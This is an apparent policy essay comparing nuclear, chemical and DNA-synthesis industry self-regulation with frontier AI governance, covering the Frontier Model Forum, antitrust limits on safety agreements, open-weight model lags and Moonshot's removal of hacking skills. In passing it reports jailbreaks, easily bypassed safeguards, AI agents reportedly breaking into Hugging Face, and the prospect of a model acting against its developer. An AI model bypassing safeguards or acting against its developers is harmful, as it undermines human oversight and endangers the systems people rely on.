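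The NRC can shut a plant whose owner ignores INPO. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had been criticizing for years, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. In January 1988 INPO's president wrote to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, blaming senior management, and the company's president and chairman both soon left. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to give the NRC its assessment of a plant by 2000, and one of these cases ended in a shutdown.

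### Did INPO make reactors safer?

The main study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), for which the political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed more than a hundred people. He describes appalling safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident and considers INPO a major reason they improved afterwards. He doesn't think INPO could have done this without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he calls the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

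The performance data fit his account. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one in the early 1990s. Reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. Camacho also cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Since a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, utilities benefited financially from much of what INPO asked them to do.

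INPO's effect is hard to separate from other changes. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and stronger companies bought some of the weaker plants. Every utility with a reactor joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. The fall in shutdowns is better evidence than the absence of another US accident like Three Mile Island, because such accidents were rare before 1979 too.

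INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure.

Secrecy makes such failures hard for outsiders to judge. Supporters argue that staff speak frankly to INPO because their words won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A public interest group asked the NRC for INPO reports, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the agency could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. The NRC and INPO work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Eighth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019).

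INPO passes the first two tests, since its rules remain in force and every utility with a reactor still submits to them. The third test needs adapting because INPO's job is to prevent accidents, not to deny anyone a technology. It probably passes that test too, although nobody can say how much it has contributed to preventing accidents.

INPO's position is now less secure. Of the nine companies in a federal programme to build new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, told Camacho it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Nieh has justified cutting NRC inspections partly by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. If Rees is right that fear of the NRC helps INPO work, those cuts could weaken INPO as well as the NRC.

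### The chemical industry's version

In 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies had a reason to want the careless ones to improve.

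The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, started Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The program had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 practices. The codes specified what kinds of work members had to do but set no targets. One required continuing reductions in waste, but a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

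King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used reports that factories had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. Responsible Care had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because some chemicals are far more harmful than others, the researchers divided each release by the amount that would trigger an emergency report if a factory spilled it:

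pollution score = sum of (pounds released ÷ reporting threshold in pounds)

The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A factory that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 20,000 pounds of the alcohol would therefore score 10 + 4 = 14. King and Lenox then compared each factory's score with what they would expect from a factory of its size and type.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, as the economists' theory predicts. They then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about the same rate.

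This doesn't prove that Responsible Care made companies worse. When companies were compared with their own past performance, the difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because this comparison relied only on companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their pollution more honestly, and the study didn't measure accidents. But none of the tests showed members improving faster, so the programme was in force and widely adopted on paper but didn't achieve its main purpose.

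By 2002 the association had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). These changes addressed the lack of outside checks that King and Lenox had criticized, so their results don't describe the current programme.

### The DNA suppliers' consortium

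Five companies, including GeneArt and DNA2.0, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members agree to screen customers and orders under a common protocol. The consortium has grown to a few dozen members in several countries, including China, and has long claimed that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Outsiders can't verify this because companies don't publish their capacity. The figure is also a poor measure of safety, since a malicious customer needs only one supplier outside the consortium.

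For most of the consortium's history, customers didn't have to buy from a member, so sellers lost little by staying out. The consortium also has no equivalent of INPO's visiting teams. When outside researchers tested its members with disguised influenza orders, it disputed the results.

The consortium does reasonably well on the first test because its protocol has lasted and become stricter. Members say they follow the protocol, but there is too little independent evidence to tell whether the consortium passes the second test. On its own, it fails the third because it can't control outsiders. The federal policy of November 2026 provides some of the missing enforcement by requiring suppliers outside the consortium to be certified too if they sell to federally funded scientists.

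### What INPO had that the others lacked

The table compares these bodies with the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's main safety association.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Gene synthesis consortium | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm to others from one member's accident** | Shared costs, stricter rules, lost public support | Damaged reputation | Probably stricter rules | Probably stricter rules |
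| **Members** | 27 in 2007 | 130 to 160 | A few dozen | Six by 2024 |
| **Who inspects them** | Teams that include staff from other utilities | Nobody; members assessed themselves | No regular outside inspectors | No known inspectors |
| **Outside enforcement** | NRC and insurers | Little connected to the programme | Federal funding rules, from 2026 | None connected to membership |
| **Cost of leaving** | Very high | Low | Low until recently | Apparently low |

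When damage falls on a whole industry, its companies have a reason to start a body but not to obey it. Responsible Care's members had that reason, and the programme still disappointed. Cheating is easier to notice when a body has few members, and inspections make it possible to prove. Someone with the power to penalise cheats must then do so, and leaving must be worse for a company than complying. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) reaches similar conclusions and adds that effective programmes need a forum for revising their rules.

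INPO also benefited from having little competition among its members. In the 1980s, each utility generally had a monopoly in its own area, and state regulators set its prices, so it lost no customers by teaching another utility how to prevent a pump failure. INPO kept its members after some states opened their electricity markets in the 1990s, so competition doesn't necessarily destroy such a body once it is established. Founding one among fierce competitors is probably harder.

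### What AI companies share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum develops recommended practices, supports research and helps companies share information about risks.

Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 that covers three kinds of information, listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*:

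- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- attempts to break into or manipulate models
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and ways to improve safeguards. The Forum planned to test sharing with non-member companies.

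The Forum publishes technical reports but keeps exchanges between members private. Its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), described both channels in written testimony for a hearing that June. The full agreement isn't public either. A comment in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that outsiders therefore can't tell how anyone would enforce it. The Forum has announced no fines or expulsions for a member that keeps a dangerous discovery to itself.

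Privacy helps here as it does at INPO, because a company will describe a weakness more openly if criminals can't read about it. Companies may also fear the government's reaction, especially after the Fable jailbreak led to export controls in June 2026. In a brief published the month before, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protection for information sharing.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also worked together outside the Forum. In 2025 they ran safety tests on each other's models, but only on those already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that fear of competition law may have discouraged them from testing unreleased models, where they could have found problems before customers did.

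The Forum's agreement is in force, and members report using it. Its requirements are too weak for compliance to mean much, because a company can apparently meet them without changing when or how it releases a model. No public evidence shows how many attacks the shared information has prevented.

### When a safety agreement breaks competition law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Under this rule, AI companies are fairly safe sharing jailbreaks with each other, since this improves each company's product and leaves them free to compete. An agreement to release new models more slowly is much riskier because it limits what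 customers can buy.

This problem reached court in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

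The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation. They therefore have to show that the leaders' statements amounted to an agreement. Supporting the same idea in public is weak evidence of an agreement, especially if the companies haven't settled what each would do. A signed schedule of release dates would be much easier to challenge.

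Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and, in his essay, asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though officials wouldn't have to join them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. The two men may have been thinking of different kinds of cooperation, because agreeing on how to test models carries much less legal risk than agreeing on how fast to develop them.

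Politicians and officials reacted coldly to the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and protection from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

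Antitrust specialists were less hostile to cooperation but mostly opposed an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) asked a panel of them whether agreements to slow AI for safety needed special protection. The most common answer was that existing law could handle such agreements but guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan they have described. The Chamber, a business group, chose the panel and published only anonymous extracts, so the answers are more useful as arguments than as a survey of opinion.

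One respondent warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case about an engineers' association. The association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work could endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence. An agreement to slow AI would face a similar problem if its only justification were that competition itself is dangerous.

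Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for shared testing and reporting, but it would protect a coordinated slowdown much less. In a business review letter, the Justice Department states only what it intends to do, and private customers can still sue. An informal waiver from the administration would have the same weakness, so companies that wanted full protection would need a statutory exemption. Congress could limit the exemption to specified risks, have officials supervise the agreement, and let the exemption expire after a year or two. Without such limits, the objection that the largest companies would use an exemption against smaller ones is convincing.

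Competition law also makes it harder for an industry body to punish its members. King and Lenox name it as one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. INPO largely avoided this problem because the NRC and the insurer could impose the heaviest penalties.

### A proposed regulator run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a stronger body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies based the plan on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them.

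FINRA has powers that the AI plan so far lacks. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a government agency. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too. The White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but it stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, as 李 (2026) reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

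The founders haven't decided who would have to join or whether the authority would test models itself. 李 reports that they don't expect the first evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Certified auditors would give the authority a better means of inspection than the Frontier Model Forum has. But unless a government, insurers or large customers insist on certification, a company that fails an audit could leave and release its model anyway.

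## How frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own regulator for a technology they built and own. In 1946 the American government owned the nuclear plants, the fissionable material and most of the secrets, so it could decide what to release and on what terms. AI companies were already selling their products when governments began to discuss conditions for releasing them.

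### A technology the state never owned

Kim contrasts AI with the internet. ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, began as a Defense Department project, and public agencies and universities designed its basic rules long before companies arrived in the 1990s. AI companies designed their own systems. Kim argues that governments therefore lost both influence over the technology and sight of where it is heading. Even the companies often learn what a model can do only after training it.

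Government testers can restore some of that visibility. In July 2026 the American centre CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, before Moonshot published its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored about 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The testers could tell officials how dangerous K3 was, but they had no power to delay it. American companies give the testers access voluntarily, usually when a model is nearly finished.

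Contracts give officials less influence over AI companies than over satellite companies, several of which have the government as their largest customer. In early 2026 the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic still released its most capable models that June.

Security clearances help officials share classified test results with company staff, but they don't give the government control over what those people already know. The 1946 Act required an FBI investigation before anyone could work with restricted data, but an AI researcher can learn a company's most valuable training methods without any clearance and then join a competitor. Requiring clearances throughout the industry would also exclude many of its foreign employees.

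*Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, predicted that governments would push AI firms to serve national security and restrict them with tools such as export controls. The June 2026 orders fit that prediction, but they could only stop Anthropic from supplying its models and gave the government no models, laboratories or researchers of its own.

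### Weights that anyone can copy

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. AISI calls this risk irreversible in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer such as Moonshot can't recall a published model the way the Atomic Energy Commission could recall uranium from a careless user. Theft has much the same effect as publication, except that the thief may keep the copy secret.

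Running the copy still takes hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 18 of them. Few hobbyists own 18 H100s, but a criminal group could rent them, and 18 is far below the 759 at which the November chip rule applies. Smaller models also catch up, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that those able to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less.

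Hosted access avoids this problem, which is why trusted-access schemes can work. The table shows how different the two forms of AI are.

| | Who developed it first | Can a buyer make more copies? | Ordinary lawful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reactor fuel** | Governments | No | Few |
| **Satellite images** | Governments | Yes, but only of the images | Many |
| **Encryption software** | Governments, then universities and companies | Yes | Very many |
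| **Hosted AI** | Companies | Yes, but only of the answers | Very many |
| **Open-weight AI** | Companies | Yes | Very many |

Open-weight AI is most like encryption software. Hosted AI is closer to satellite imaging, because the company keeps the system and sells its output. The satellite comparison is imperfect because satellite images can't be used to build another satellite, while a model's outputs can be used to train another model that copies much of its ability, a process called distillation.

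The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking. Fable's safeguards block requests for help with attacks, so its answers would have taught K3 little about attacks. If so, safeguards on a hosted model also limit what its imitators learn. But the protection didn't last. Three months later, Moonshot's next model was much better at hacking.

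### How far behind are the open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached its score on about 1 September. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the first closed model to reach its score.

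Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months for the first part of 2026. For hacking, AISI found in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that gap for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI and Barry used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened after July.

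The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two, although poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests. Raschka also notes that companies may have had stronger models before releasing them. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

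These gaps limit how long a licence or screening scheme can keep an ability from anyone. Suppose a company offers a new model only to approved defenders, who need 14 days to get access and another 90 to find and fix their most serious flaws. They finish 76 days early if an equally capable open model appears after 180 days, but 11 days late if it appears after 93.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months later GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, with safeguards that were easy to bypass. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open model at hacking. The restrictions on Mythos Preview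 therefore gave defenders a useful but short head start.

A licence that applied only to American closed models would have the same time limit. The White House's voluntary framework already leaves out open models. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban on American releases alone would have done little to keep these abilities from attackers, because the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

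China has more power over its own developers. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a Reuters story. These rules would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking than to a specialized tool, and China would have to decide whether publishing weights counts as an export. But if China did restrict such models, it could widen the gap in a way that no American licence could.

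### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot has already imposed a limit on itself. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed the model steadily improving at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used later in training. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

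The company then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts at each task and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
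| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, so the public still got a much better hacking tool than Moonshot had offered before. Much of its hacking skill evidently comes from being good at programming.

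Moonshot said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures it succeeded, because K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removal also kept it below DeepSeek's model, which the full version would have beaten. However, these figures come from in-house tests, and the principle sets no fixed limit, so it allows open models to become more dangerous as closed ones improve. Someone with enough skill and computing power could also train the published model on the missing material.

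Even so, Moonshot did more than the law required and published a comparison of the model with and without the material, which few companies have done. A regulator could ask every developer for the same comparison.

### One model, many uses

Few people have a legitimate need for highly enriched uranium or phone-hacking software, so restricting them does the public little harm. But a single AI model can translate a letter, write software and look for ways to hack into a bank. When Commerce restricted Fable in June 2026 because of its hacking ability, lawyers who used it for legal work lost access too. Encryption is the closest precedent, because the same product hid criminals' messages and protected online shoppers.

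Mozilla's examples include speech models for the Māori language and a phone app that works offline to diagnose disease in East African farmers' cassava plants. Commercial suppliers would have little reason to build either, and a hosted model can't work offline. But these projects don't need the most capable models, so a control that applied only to frontier AI could leave them unaffected.

Good and bad uses are much harder to separate in computer security. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital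 can't.

Moonshot's experience suggests that a developer can remove some dangerous ability without losing much else. Its K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of programming agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4 percent. This approach would disrupt honest users much less than withdrawing a model, but it also leaves much more of the danger in place.

### Disagreement about the danger

When the United States began licensing private reactors, people already knew what a nuclear weapon could do. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that accounts of AI catastrophe were less detailed than accounts of nuclear war, and that specialists disagreed about how serious the risks were.

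The evidence on hacking has become much more concrete since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. People still interpret such evidence differently. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, asked in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) whether he had misjudged their risks. He also thought the strain on emergency security teams might mean the system was working, since more people were finding and fixing flaws.

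Disagreement about the kind of harm may matter even more than disagreement about its size. Customer screening makes sense if the main danger is a criminal using a model, but it does nothing about a model that acts against its developer's wishes, which may happen before there are any customers. People mainly worried about the second danger would want controls on training and internal testing, while those mainly worried about lost jobs or political manipulation would want different rules.

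### Three possible futures

Vermeer doesn't choose one historical model for AI. He matches different models to different ways the technology might develop:

| If AI is... | Vermeer's suggested model | Evidence against using it |
|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on equipment officials can watch | Nuclear technology, with an international agency | Dangerous models that people can build with ordinary hardware |
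| Not very dangerous | The internet, with standards set mostly by engineers and companies | A major attack that would have failed without AI |
| Dangerous but cheap to develop | Genetic engineering, with limits agreed among researchers and public bodies | Leading developers ignoring the agreed limits |

His caution about the encryption controls applies to the third case, because those controls set national security against economic interests. In the 1970s, biologists worried that altered microbes might cause cancer and voluntarily paused some experiments. Researchers everywhere respected the pause, and participants at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on rules for resuming the work. The field was small and its members mostly agreed on the risk. Later limits on editing human embryos were less successful, and a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018.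 In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, but even many of its signatories ignored it.

An AI capability can also move between Vermeer's categories. Training a leading model still takes a huge number of advanced chips, and 72 percent of those chips have gone to the United States since 2022, by Epoch's count. That fits the nuclear model fairly well. But a few months later, someone can download a model with a similar capability and run it on rented computers, which is much closer to the third case. Vermeer's approach works only if governments can regulate different kinds of AI separately, as he acknowledges, and open weights make that difficult.

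### How much can nuclear history teach?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is software, changes faster, comes from private companies and has many more uses. The paper accepts these differences but defends three limited uses of nuclear history: as a source of concepts for thinking about rivalry between states, as a source of examples of what not to do, and as proof that governments have seriously considered radical proposals.

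The best evidence against this defence would be that the comparison keeps misleading people in practice, for example if governments set up a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) whose inspectors had nothing they could reliably count. Some researchers in the review want inspectors to count chips, but they admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that uranium has no equivalent of published model weights.

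The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich is more wary of simple parallels. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she disputes the claim that nuclear technology, unlike AI, had a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where that line was, and governments settled it through negotiation. She also rejects the story that Hiroshima simply shocked leaders into controlling the bomb, since the IAEA opened only in 1957. States adopted the rules they would accept, which were not always the most reliable. An AI institution closely modeled on a nuclear one would be evidence against her view if it worked, but nobody has yet built one.

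Röhrlich and the review both reject copying the earlier cases, so they disagree less than it may seem. Her history also weakens the common argument that AI can't be regulated because it has no obvious line between civil and military uses. In her account, people had to negotiate that line for nuclear technology.

### Returning AI to the state

Some people want governments to run AI development. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI with human-level abilities. Others suggest an international laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. The most ambitious proposals revive the plan in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international organization.

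State control could restore powers that governments lack under licensing. The state could choose the staff, keep the weights secret, decline to sell and slow down without losing customers to a competitor. Those are good reasons to consider state control if the models become too dangerous for any company to hold. But a national project meant to win a race might give up the freedom to slow down, since its managers would be under pressure to move faster.

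Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and one study in the review concludes that an AI project with similar security would also leak its main ideas. The Soviet Union rejected the American version of the international plan, apparently because it would have preserved American dominance. Vermeer thinks a monopoly on frontier AI may be just as unrealistic as the permanent nuclear monopoly some Americans once expected.

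The gap between the leading American models and open-weight models is the most useful evidence on how much state ownership would achieve. If foreign developers keep publishing similar models within months, taking over the American companies would give the government very little to withhold. If the gap grew to several years, state ownership would be much more powerful, but the government might then be able to achieve the same aims by regulating the few leading companies.

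### Do controls on commercial technology mostly fail?

Sceptics of controls can point to encryption and spyware, which both spread despite export rules. Vermeer thinks governments might have similar trouble restricting open AI models. A statement Mozilla published in 2023 goes further, arguing that openness and broad access are the way to reduce harm from AI.

The record of licensed reactor fuel is evidence against the general claim that controls fail. The sceptics' argument is stronger for software, but a delay of a few months can still be worthwhile if defenders use it well.

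Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a middle position. He accepts that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The sceptics would have a strong case if criminals adopted new kinds of attack just as early whether or not companies restricted their best models. If those attacks became common only after an open model could carry them out, the restrictions probably delayed them. Investigators could test this by recording which models attackers used and when, although criminals who run a model on their own computers leave far fewer records than customers of a hosted one.
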